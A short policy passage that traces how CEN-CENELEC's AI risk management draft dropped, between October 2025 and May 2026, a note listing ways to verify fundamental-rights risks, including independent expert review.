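A change in the risk management draft is more relevant to evaluation. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC took the definition of "verification" in the EN 18286 draft from the risk management draft of the time. The definition included a note on ways a provider could check risks to fundamental rights, such as consulting people who might be affected, testing in real-world conditions, getting a review from independent experts, and consulting the public bodies that protect those rights.

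The May 2026 version of CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft defines verification without the earlier note on what it "can include". That optional wording never imposed a duty, and the drafters may have moved the note's content elsewhere, since the new version has a clause on real-world testing and an annex on fundamental rights. But the definition no longer mentions independent review, which was one of the few forms of outside checking in any of these texts.
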